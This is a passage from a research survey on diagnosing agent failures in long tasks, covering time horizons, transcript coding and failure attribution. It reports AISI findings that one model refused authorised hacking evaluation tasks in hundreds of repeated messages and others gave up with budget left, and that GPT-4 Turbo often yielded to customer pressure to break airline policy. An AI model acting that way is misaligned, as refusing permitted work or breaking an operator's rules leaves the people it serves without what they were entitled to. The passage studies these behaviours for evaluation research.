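In long runs, a problem with how the scaffold manages an agent's memory can look like a fault in the agent. When the record grows too long for the model's input, compaction replaces the older part with a summary. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), a configuration error made 98% of the full summaries fail, so the agents kept only a fragment of their history. They repeated work, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time. Anyone who read those transcripts without knowing about the error might have blamed the agents' planning or given them a larger budget, which would not have fixed the problem.

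Compaction may hurt performance slightly even when it works as intended. In *SkillHorizon*, when a step depended on an earlier result, agents passed on the first try 84.5% of the time if that result was still in their input word for word, and 77.2% if compaction had removed it. Retries closed most of the gap, but agents needed about twice as many when the result had been removed. The removed information wasn't domain knowledge, since the agent had produced or read it earlier in the same run and could look it up again.

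Liu and colleagues also found that runs with compaction completed 71% of their goals, while runs without it completed only 37%. An agent that stops early never fills its input, so the runs without compaction include many that ended too soon. The difference therefore doesn't show that summaries improve an agent's work.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of long tasks combines endurance with knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,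 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update, reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

The original paper attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. In the terms used here, these are mostly general competence. But this can't be confirmed from the horizon alone, because longer tasks also tend to differ from shorter ones in subject.

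Suppose all the 15-minute tasks in a test are ordinary programming, while half of the four-hour tasks require breaking into compiled programs. An agent that can finish any programming task but knows nothing about such attacks would pass every short task and half the long ones, so its 50% horizon would be about four hours. If it learned how the attacks work, its horizon would rise well beyond four hours, although its endurance hadn't changed.

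The mix of subjects can easily have this effect when there are few tasks of each length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks would take a person one to four hours, the range that covered the leading models' progress in 2025. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) says task selection is probably the most important source of uncertainty, with about 230 tasks covering lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) also acknowledges that METR's original tasks all involved software or research and that AI ability varies greatly by type of task.

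Knowledge also affects how human task times are measured. METR timed people who already had expertise in the field, so one task that takes an hour may rest on years of training while another needs only patience. METR also bases a task's length on successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which makes the trend much more robust than any single horizon.

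An extra hour of human work does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons measured endurance alone, a task ten times longer should have been clearly harder in both ranges.

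Progress on checkable tasks may also be weak evidence of progress on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

A horizon also depends on the budget. AISI calculates horizons for its own hacking tasks with a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Under it, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. When AISI removed the cap, the latest models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a horizon for them.

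## Coding transcripts and locating the decisive error

Hints, subgoal tests and larger budgets all require an evaluator to run the agent again. The transcripts of its failed attempts already exist, so reading them often takes the least effort when looking for a cause. Researchers code transcripts systematically by assigning each one, or each mistake in it, to a category with a written definition. Coding can cover thousands of attempts and reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But a reader sees only what the agent did and has to infer what it would have done with more knowledge or persistence.

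### Samples, codebooks and coders

To estimate how common a kind of failure is, an evaluator needs a random sample of transcripts. Reading only the ones that look interesting can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how often it happens. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen failures end with the agent giving up, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. Repeated attempts at one task tend to fail in similar ways, so the sample should cover many tasks. It should also include successful attempts, because a habit that seems to cause failures may be just as common in the successes.

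The categories and the rules for applying them make up the codebook. Without a rule, readers will apply a category like "gave up" differently. On the headline task, the agent that wrote "No Data" after two failed installations clearly gave up, but it is less clear whether the agent that skipped the check at step 9 did. One possible rule is that an agent gave up if it stopped with no answer and more than half its budget left. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question and reading transcripts to refine it into a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. The evaluator then tests the list on transcripts that weren't used to write it.

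Two people then code the same transcripts without consulting each other. If they often disagree, either the definitions are vague or the transcripts don't contain enough evidence to tell the categories apart.

### Cohen's kappa and the airline benchmark

A high rate of agreement can be worthless. If two coders each label a random 90% of transcripts "planning error", they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ as the rate expected by chance,

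κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

Kirgis and colleagues' study of τ-bench Airline provides real numbers to work with. In each of the benchmark's 50 tasks, an agent serves a simulated airline customer and has to follow a written policy. The team suspected that the benchmark itself was causing some of the failures. It asked language models whether failed attempts should have counted as correct, and then checked every task by hand. Its verdicts compare with GPT-5's as follows:

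| | GPT-5: flawed task | GPT-5: sound task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team: flawed task | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Team: sound task | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The team and GPT-5 agreed on 36 of the 50 tasks, or 72%. The team labeled half the tasks flawed and GPT-5 labeled 70% flawed, so by chance both would label a task flawed 35% of the time and sound 15% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with the team on 40 tasks, gives 0.60.

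Kappa doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. GPT-5 missed only two of the flawed tasks but wrongly flagged twelve sound ones. It is useful for initial screening but unreliable for final decisions, because using its labels alone would have attributed many of the agents' own failures to flawed tasks.

The flawed tasks lowered the scores considerably. Averaged over 13 models, agents passed a task five times out of five at a rate of 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, which implies only 1.6% on the flawed ones. The team developed its criteria from tasks that agents almost never passed, so it may have been quicker to find fault with hard tasks, and removing hard tasks raises the average whether or not they are flawed. But a separate review at Amazon classified 41 of the 50 tasks the same way, so this bias probably explains little of the increase.

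The transcripts also revealed differences that were not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass rates. Both had the rules in their instructions, so neither lacked the relevant knowledge.

### METR's "real", "spurious" and "tradeoff" failures

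In 2024, METR proposed a codebook for capability tests that sorts failures by how easily a developer could fix them:

| Category | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | Refusing on ethical grounds; giving up, or attempting an easier version, with plenty of budget left |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | Lacking expertise in a technical subject; forgetting the goal |
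| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for one task but may do harm on others | Dropping an approach too easily; pursuing a hopeless one for too long |

Missing knowledge can count as either a spurious or a real failure. If an agent doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious, because adding the same few sentences to every prompt would fix it. The failure is real when the agent lacks a fact that matters only for one task. For example, an agent that has never heard of raking has a real failure, even though one page of a textbook would fix it.

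Persistence failures are harder to classify. Quitting the whole task with budget left is spurious, but abandoning one approach too soon is a tradeoff, since an agent trained never to abandon an approach would waste effort on bad ones. The agent that quit after two failed installations did both. According to METR's guidance, an attentive person with no expertise in the field should be able to spot and correct a spurious habit, and the mistake should recur in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is.

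METR described the scheme as an informed guess. It had not yet used the scheme in a full evaluation, or tested whether the three types are natural groups that respond to fixes as expected. Evaluators who count spurious failures differently from real ones when judging danger are relying on that untested distinction.

### Refusal and resignation in 6,390 transcripts

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published one of the largest studies to code transcripts of hacking agents. It covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted 71 private tasks ten times. The models came from two unnamed developers, A and B, and AISI numbered each developer's models from oldest to newest. The newest, A4 and B5, solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Whenever a model wrote a message without using a tool, the scaffold automatically prompted it to continue, up to a limit of 2.5 million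 tokens.

AISI's staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then used software to measure how common the problems were. The most serious problem involved model B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent these through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted all of these attempts as failures to hack, so AISI could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused.

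Three other models, A1, B2 and B3, tended to give up. As a task went on, they wrote longer messages and used tools less. AISI had GPT-4.1 scan the messages from failed attempts at ten tasks. In 20% to 60% of their messages, B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable with the information provided, asked for more information, or gave instructions to the user. The automatic prompts to continue evidently didn't get them working again, so keeping an agent running isn't enough to make it persist.

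The same scans found almost no refusals or resignations in A4 and B5. For B5, this result is misleading. A keyword search found a standard refusal sentence in 10% of its transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. The scan covered only a small sample of attempts, and only the commentary that models write alongside their actions. More than three quarters of B5's commentary messages were empty, which left little text that could reveal a resignation.

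The result for A4 is easier to believe because staff who read its transcripts described a different weakness, switching back and forth between approaches. But Zheng and colleagues later found that agents stopped early in two thirds of research-engineering runs, so the near absence of resignation in the newest models AISI tested doesn't carry over to other tasks and scaffolds.

### HORIZON and its automated judge

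Human coders can't read thousands of long transcripts, so researchers increasingly have a language model apply the codebook. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used this method on HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They collected 3,132 transcripts from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, including 1,995 failures. The model judge sorted the failures into seven categories, including planning errors, misread instructions and memory limits. Planning errors were the most common category for both agents, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's.

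To check the categories, two experts independently coded 40 failed transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.61. The model judge's labels agreed with a human's at 0.84, but Wang and colleagues compared the judge with only one of the annotators. The higher agreement may mean only that the judge applies the categories as that annotator does, not that its labels are more accurate.

If chance agreement was 30%, the two people agreed on about 29 of the 40 transcripts, and the judge agreed with one of them on about 36. The judge could have agreed with the other person on as few as 25, for a kappa of about 0.46. With so few transcripts, the gap between the judge's agreement with the first person and the two people's agreement with each other could also be partly luck. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence intervals for kappa overlap, running from about 0.41 to 0.81 for the two people and from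 0.70 to 0.98 for the judge and the first person.

High agreement also doesn't show that the labels identify causes. In the robot tasks, 94.9% of failures counted as planning errors. But the agent only had to write a plan from a list of permitted actions, and the simulator then carried out that plan. Almost any mistake would therefore look like bad planning, even one caused by not knowing how the robot's gripper works. On operating-system tasks, where agents could respond to the results of their actions, planning errors made up only 36.7% of failures.

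### Codebooks that leave out missing knowledge

HORIZON has seven failure categories but none for missing domain knowledge, so such failures end up in other categories. In one example, a user asks a database agent to list "churned" customers. The agent assumes this means anyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, but the organisation defines it differently. HORIZON treats this as a problem with the instruction, but someone who worked there would have known the definition.

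This omission is common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines 27 papers on agent failures into six clusters, such as tool errors, planning failures and decline over long tasks, but none of them covers a lack of expertise. If a study using a codebook like this finds that planning errors dominate, that isn't evidence that the agents had the expertise they needed.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, include a category for missing knowledge. They define it as lacking the domain, environment or common-sense assumptions needed for a task with incomplete instructions. They also warn that an agent missing this knowledge can appear in a transcript to be choosing the wrong tool, misreading a constraint or following an inefficient workflow, which other codebooks would classify as general incompetence.

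They then tested repairs by running the agents again. An automated system read failed transcripts from small models on seven business tasks and rewrote the scaffold to fix the problems it found. The new scaffolds significantly improved results for 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task. Of the successful changes, 81% addressed knowledge failures, and the same share addressed failures to follow instructions. Knowledge was therefore one of the two leading problems in this study, which had a category for it. However, a new scaffold often changed several things at once, which makes it unclear how much each change contributed. On one budgeting task, for example, a small model improved from 75.0% to 98.3% after receiving a detailed plan, a shorter list of tools and a check that stopped it repeating messages.

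### Fatal and harmless mistakes

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) coded 310 attempts by three models at diagnosing faults in cloud computing systems, and compared the mistakes in failed and successful attempts. Some mistakes turned out to be harmless. Kimi K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful attempts, often for good reason, because an engineer may need to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. A coder who had read only the failures might have blamed them on repetition.

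Other mistakes were much more common in failed attempts, including stopping too early, losing track of the conversation and not recognising when the task was finished. Sebin and colleagues call these fatal, but the comparison shows only a correlation. A difficult fault may cause an agent both to lose track and to fail. The line between fatal and recoverable mistakes is also unclear, because they describe incorrect verification as the strongest predictor of failure in one place and as recoverable in another. An agent that confidently submits a wrong diagnosis has verified it badly almost by definition, so incorrect verification would predict failure even if something else had caused the wrong diagnosis.

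They recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish. Applying that rule to a random half of new attempts would show whether poor verification was the cause.

### Searching for the decisive error

A failed transcript usually contains several mistakes. In the IBM study, the average ranged from 2.6 kinds of mistake per failed attempt for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Some researchers therefore look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the attempt that ended with −0.127, the decisive error is at step 7, where the agent adjusted the weights only once. The regression at step 8 is also wrong, but only because it uses those weights.

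The standard test for such methods is Who&When, a set of 184 failed attempts by multi-agent systems. For each attempt, human annotators marked the decisive step and the agent responsible for it. Software assembled the team of agents in 126 of the attempts, and these transcripts have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and are often much longer.

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, describe a method that works in four stages:

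1. A language model reads the task and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between, and describes how the work should have gone. This keeps it from adopting the agent's own mistaken assumptions.
2. The model summarises the transcript at several levels of detail and marks steps that depart from the description.
3. It labels the links between those steps, to separate a step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on. It drops errors that the agent later corrected or never used.
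4. For up to three remaining candidates, it judges whether correcting the step would have produced the right answer. It then compares its choice with the neighbouring steps.

The table shows how often several methods picked exactly the same step as the annotators. Each figure is the method's best result across the language models tested with it.

| Method | Up to ten steps (126 attempts) | Hand-built systems (58 attempts) |
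|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading the whole transcript | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| CHIEF, as its developers report | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, in Rafi and colleagues' tests | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| AgentScope | 77.8% | 34.5% |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which builds a diagram of how information passed between steps and searches backwards from the failure. CHIEF's accuracy was much lower when Rafi and colleagues ran it with the language models they used for FALAT, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which checks the transcript against rules, such as one requiring each action to match the reasoning before it. AgentScope's lead over FALAT on the hand-built systems is about three transcripts.

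On the hand-built systems, even the best method picks the wrong step about two times in three. FALAT's best result rises to 53.4% if an answer within five steps of the annotated step counts as correct. This is accurate enough to tell a developer where to start reading, but five steps on the headline task could separate a failed installation from a mistake in the weighting.

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which turns tool specifications and the organisation's policies into executable checks, such as whether the agent got the user's confirmation before deleting data. AgentRx runs the relevant checks at every step, and then a language model uses the log of violations to choose the critical step and one of nine types of failure. Microsoft tested it on 115 failed attempts that people had annotated. Its accuracy was 23.6 percentage points higher than simply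 prompting a model at locating the critical step, and 22.9 points higher at identifying the type of failure. The checks work well for broken rules, but they may miss mistakes such as raking once instead of repeatedly, which doesn't violate any tool's specification.

AgentRx also looks for a slightly different error, the first one from which the agent could not recover. The agent that set out to repair all fourteen scripts when only three mattered made its decisive error at the start, when it chose that plan. But it could still have changed course until it had too few tokens left to finish, so its first unrecoverable step came much later.

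The human annotations also have problems. Bi and colleagues say that Who&When typically marks the first step that contains a potential mistake, although capable agents often repair early mistakes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that the decisive step is often ambiguous and that finding it may take substantial expertise in the field. An annotator who had never heard of raking would find nothing wrong with step 7, because the code ran without an error, and might blame the failure on the skipped check at step 9.

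### Correcting the step and running the agent again

FALAT, CHIEF and AgentScope rely on a language model to predict what would have happened if the suspected step had been correct, rather than rerunning the agent, and Microsoft describes no reruns for AgentRx either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would therefore treat these methods' diagnoses as hypotheses. Researchers can test a diagnosis directly by restoring the situation just before the suspected step, correcting the step and letting the agent continue.

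*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method for testing whether a step caused an attempt to fail. A language model proposes several small corrections to the step, and the system reruns the rest of the attempt with each one. If at least one correction leads to success, the step counts as a cause. When the system can't execute the later steps, it predicts their results instead, so the finding again relies on a model's opinion.

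One success after a correction doesn't show that the corrected step caused the failure, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. If it would succeed in 20% of reruns from that point with nothing corrected, then five useless corrections would still have a 67% chance of producing at least one success, which would lead the evaluator to blame a harmless step. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes ReplayRCA, which guards against this by comparing changed actions with repeats of the original action, which serve as placebos. Shah's Causal Agent Replay also measures how often the outcome changes by chance, though its validation used synthetic cases with known causes.

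Restoring the earlier situation is also difficult. Rerunning the headline task from step 7 requires the same installed packages, merged data and conversation history. If a package has changed since the first attempt, the agent may fail or succeed for a reason unrelated to the correction.

Researchers can also create cases where the decisive error is known by inserting one into a successful attempt. Bi and colleagues built a second test set, AgentErrata, by inserting faults such as loops and premature stops, keeping only faults that made the whole task fail. AgentScope located between 28% and 54% of them, depending on the language model. Inserted faults may not resemble natural ones, however. An agent that an experimenter forced to stop had the facts it needed, so these cases can't show whether a method would recognise an agent that stopped because it lacked one.

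A successful rerun shows where an attempt went wrong but not why. If an evaluator corrects step 7 by writing the raking function into the transcript, the agent will probably report −0.118, whether it had never heard of raking or had known the method and been careless. A correction that contains the solution has the same limitation as a hint made of worked code.

### Why did the agent give up?

The agent that quit at step 3, possibly because it didn't know about older package versions, shows how much a label can depend on the codebook. These codebooks could label it as follows:

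| Codebook | Plausible labels |
|---|---|
| METR (2024) | Spurious, because it quit with budget left; tradeoff, because it dropped an approach too easily; or real, because it lacked expertise |
| AISI | Resignation |
| HORIZON | Planning error or false assumption |
| IBM study | Premature termination |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning failure, which includes premature answers, or knowledge failure |

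Two coders could agree perfectly on the label "resignation" or "premature termination" and still be wrong about why the agent stopped. They can see in the transcript that it stopped, but not which fact it lacked, because the agent never wrote that fact down. Coders without expertise in the field will miss the gap in knowledge, so coding studies probably attribute too many failures to weak persistence and too few to missing knowledge.

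The agent's own explanation may not identify the decisive error. In one of AISI's transcripts, A1 ends with a farewell message blaming its lack of access to the program files it had to analyse. That message is consistent with three explanations: the files may have been missing because of a fault in the test, A1 might have found them with more effort, or an expert might have known how to attack the program without them, as in one of AISI's sample tasks, where the agent can reach its target only over a network. AISI says that working out whether a particular behaviour caused an outcome is a task for future research.

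Isolated retests like those of Song and colleagues can show that an agent was able to perform the step it got wrong. When an agent has quit, an evaluator can restore the attempt just before it stopped and continue it in four ways: unchanged, with an instruction to keep working, with the missing fact, and with both. Suppose the agent that wrote "No Data" succeeds in 5% of unchanged reruns, 10% with the instruction, 70% with the missing fact (a sentence about older package versions), and 75% with both. Then the main cause was missing knowledge, despite the label. If the agent instead succeeded in 70% of reruns with the instruction and 10% with the fact, the label would be right.

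Four sets of reruns for every failure would be expensive, but a sample is enough to correct the counts from a larger coding study. If coders label 400 transcripts "gave up", an evaluator could restore and rerun 40 chosen at random. If 15 of those succeed when the agent is given the missing fact, but not when it is told to keep working, then about 150 of the 400 probably belong under missing knowledge.

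## Correlations across domains

Hints, reruns and transcript coding all examine individual attempts. Another approach compares existing scores for many models across many tests. If success depends on general agentic competence, models that do well in one field should do well in others. Specialist knowledge should show up in the exceptions, such as a model that is better at hacking than its other results would predict. These studies are inexpensive because public leaderboards already hold scores for hundreds of models. But their results are easy to over-interpret, since models can resemble or differ from one another for many reasons besides competence.

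### Factor analysis with four invented models

Suppose four models each take a quiz and a practical exercise in statistics, and a quiz and a practical exercise in hacking.

| Model | Statistics quiz | Statistics exercise | Hacking quiz | Hacking exercise | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 | +30 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 20 | 10 | −20 |
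| D | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| Mean | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | |

The last column works as a general score. A is 30 points above the mean on every test, and B is 10 points above. C and D have the same general score, but in statistics C does 10 points better than that score predicts, and in hacking 10 points worse. D shows the opposite pattern. The general score accounts for 90% of the variation in the table, and the contrast between C and D accounts for the other 10%.

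Factor analysis does something similar for many tests at once. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between the tests. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the test depends on it. With one general factor and a separate factor for each field, the model for a standardised score is

score = *a* × general factor + *b* × field factor + error,

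where *a* and *b* are the test's loadings. If the factors are independent of one another, two tests from different fields correlate at *a*₁*a*₂, and two tests from the same field correlate at *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂. In the table, tests from different fields correlate at 0.8 and tests from the same field at 1. The general factor therefore explains 80% of each test's variance, and the field factor explains 20%.

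This is less than the 90% from the simple average because the model allows for A being good at statistics and, separately, good at hacking. The table can't show whether A is generally competent or its developer trained it specifically in both fields. Adding more fields helps distinguish these explanations, unless the developer trained A in those too.

A strong general factor may also reflect broad knowledge rather than agentic competence. A model that has learned from more text may know more about every field, which alone would raise all its scores. To distinguish the two, a study needs some tests that demand a lot of planning and persistence and others that demand almost none.

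### How much one factor explains

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explained more than 57% (0.76 squared) of the variance in each. In human test scores, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

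Haznitrama and colleagues also tested ten models on three kinds of puzzle adapted from neuropsychology: completing an abstract pattern, searching a set of boxes for hidden tokens, and working out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, yet the models' average puzzle score correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. The general factor therefore probably reflects more than breadth of knowledge. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.97, and newer models may just be better at both kinds of test.

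The largest study of individual subjects uses MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects. They estimated a general score for each model and a score in each subject, then compared the two rankings:

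| Subject | Rank correlation with the general score |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.000 |
| Computer security | 0.981 |
| Virology | 0.981 |
| Machine learning | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

Most subjects are near the top of this range, and the main exceptions are quantitative. When many models score close to chance on a subject, their ranking is noisy, which may explain part of the result for college mathematics. But several mathematics and physics subjects depart from the general score in the same direction, which noise alone wouldn't produce, so some models evidently have a quantitative strength or weakness that their other scores don't predict.

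The near-perfect agreement elsewhere is partly built into the statistical method, which pulls each subject's scores towards the general score unless the data are strong enough to prevent it. The method can't explain all of the agreement, since the raw scores in two subjects typically correlate at 0.916. The method also gave no weight to 2,589 questions, about a fifth of the total, because success on them didn't rise with ability. These questions were especially common in virology and a few other subjects. Models got only 17.1% of them right, worse than guessing, and stronger models did slightly worse than weaker ones. The answer keys may be wrong, or the models may share misconceptions. Either way, the figure of 0.981 for virology mostly reflects the virology questions that follow the same pattern as other subjects.

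The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. About 98% of the models are community-made variants of a small number of originals, so thousands of them share most of their training. Because MMLU requires no planning or persistence, the correlations show only that a model that knows one subject usually knows the others, not whether general agentic competence exists.

### When two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

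Some leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which are meant to resemble paid professional work or require a model to use tools over many steps. If general agentic competence is a distinct ability, these benchmarks might form a group of their own. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for such a group on a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two customer-service simulations from the same family as τ-bench Airline. The dataset had 421 model configurations, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately, but only 96 had scores on all twelve.

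Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks share a factor of their own after an adjustment for release date. A second factor counted as real only if it captured more variation than the second factor in 95% of random datasets of the same size. In units where each benchmark contributes 1, the threshold was 1.57 and the second factor reached 0.91. By this rule there was one factor, and the economic benchmarks were part of it. They clustered together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, but no criterion supported that number.

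In the second, predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, and the reduction in error was larger than chance would readily produce. A single general score therefore misses some predictive information, even though the structural test found no factor beyond the general one.

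The two results are compatible because a second factor can be too weak to pass the first test and still improve predictions slightly. The improvement appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. It was not specific to economic work, since the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. Nobody has shown that planning or persistence accounts for whatever the general score misses.

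The 77% doesn't establish that academic tests predict agent tasks well, because when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a better test.

### Knowledge tests and agent tasks

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. It compared models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems with their scores on four agent benchmarks. The agent benchmarks covered software repair, command-line work and customer service in retail and airlines. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs.

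These correlations are weak evidence that a model's knowledge barely predicts how well it acts. The comparison involves only twelve models, and each correlation uses fewer because some scores were missing. To be clearly different from zero, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction with twelve models, and stronger than 0.71 with eight. The twenty correlations also come from the same few models, so their mostly negative signs amount to much less than twenty separate pieces of evidence.

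The scores also fell within a narrow range, with most models between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on the mathematics test GSM8K. This hides a relationship that would be obvious across a wider range. If knowledge and agent scores correlate at 0.8 among all models, the expected correlation falls to about 0.32 in a study whose models span only a quarter of the usual spread in knowledge. With a sample of twelve models, the measured correlation could easily be negative.

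The two sets of scores also describe different versions of each model. The knowledge scores came from base models, which have only learned to predict text, while the agent scores came from versions trained further to follow instructions and use tools. This later training differs between developers, so two models that started with the same knowledge could get different agent scores. Qin and colleagues took the scores from developers' own reports and could only partly standardise the scaffolds.

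They also noticed that a few models, such as GLM-4.5, did well on every kind of agent benchmark, and suggested that these models might have a universal agentic ability. General competence would produce this pattern, but so would training a model separately on software repair, command-line work and customer service, as with model A in the invented table.

A later paper, *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), found much stronger correlations. From almost 60,000 questions and short problems in 19 non-agentic benchmarks, it selected the 100 that best predicted models' scores on each of four agent benchmarks. It chose the items using 13 models, predicted the score of a fourteenth, and repeated this until every model had been left out once. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.81, but it was only 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark featured most prominently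 in *APTBench*.

Part of the difference is that PACE picks individual items that separate strong models from one another, whereas an MMLU average mixes such items with thousands of questions that every strong model gets right. So static tests contain information about agent performance, even when their overall scores don't reveal it. Fourteen models is a small sample, though, and the predictions may fail for a new model that differs from those used to choose the items.

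Test items can predict a model's score on a benchmark without showing why the model succeeds. SWE-bench Verified is text-only, yet 65 of the 100 items selected to predict scores on it tested image understanding. Fixing bugs in text doesn't require solving visual puzzles. More likely, the puzzles happen to separate the strongest models, perhaps because the developers with the best coding data also have the best image data.

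### What makes a task harder than its length

The studies above look for models that do better than expected. Another approach is to look for tasks that agents find harder than expected. In 2026 a researcher tried this with the task data behind METR's time horizons. METR's curves predict each agent's success rate on a task from the task's length. If the predicted rate for a two-hour task is 60% but the agent manages only 40%, the task is 20 percentage points harder than expected for its length. The task's other features, including its field, should help explain this gap.

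The analysis covered METR's longer tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The researcher placed GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment, with the tools that an agent would have, and asked it to grade the task on about 25 yes-or-no features. Some of them bear directly on knowledge and competence:

| Feature | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Close to training data | The task resembles standard coding, data analysis or debugging, and needs no unusual skills or domain knowledge |
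| Only known approaches | The agent can succeed by combining methods it already knows how to carry out |
| Cheap checking | The agent can find out its exact score as often as it likes |
| Many short pieces | The longest subtask takes under 5% of the time an expert needs for the whole |
| Easy handover | Experts could take turns, each doing a tenth of the work, without losing much time |

For each task, the researcher averaged how far the success of four agents differed from what was expected. The agents were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The researcher then compared these averages with each task feature using three measures: the correlation, the difference in average difficulty between tasks with and without the feature, and how well the feature predicted whether a task was harder or easier than expected.

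Testing 25 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold gives a 72% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The researcher therefore used a stricter threshold and named the three most promising features in advance. One covered tasks that need no new ideas and whose score can be estimated. Another covered tasks that an agent could either solve by routine or improve on step by step with known methods.

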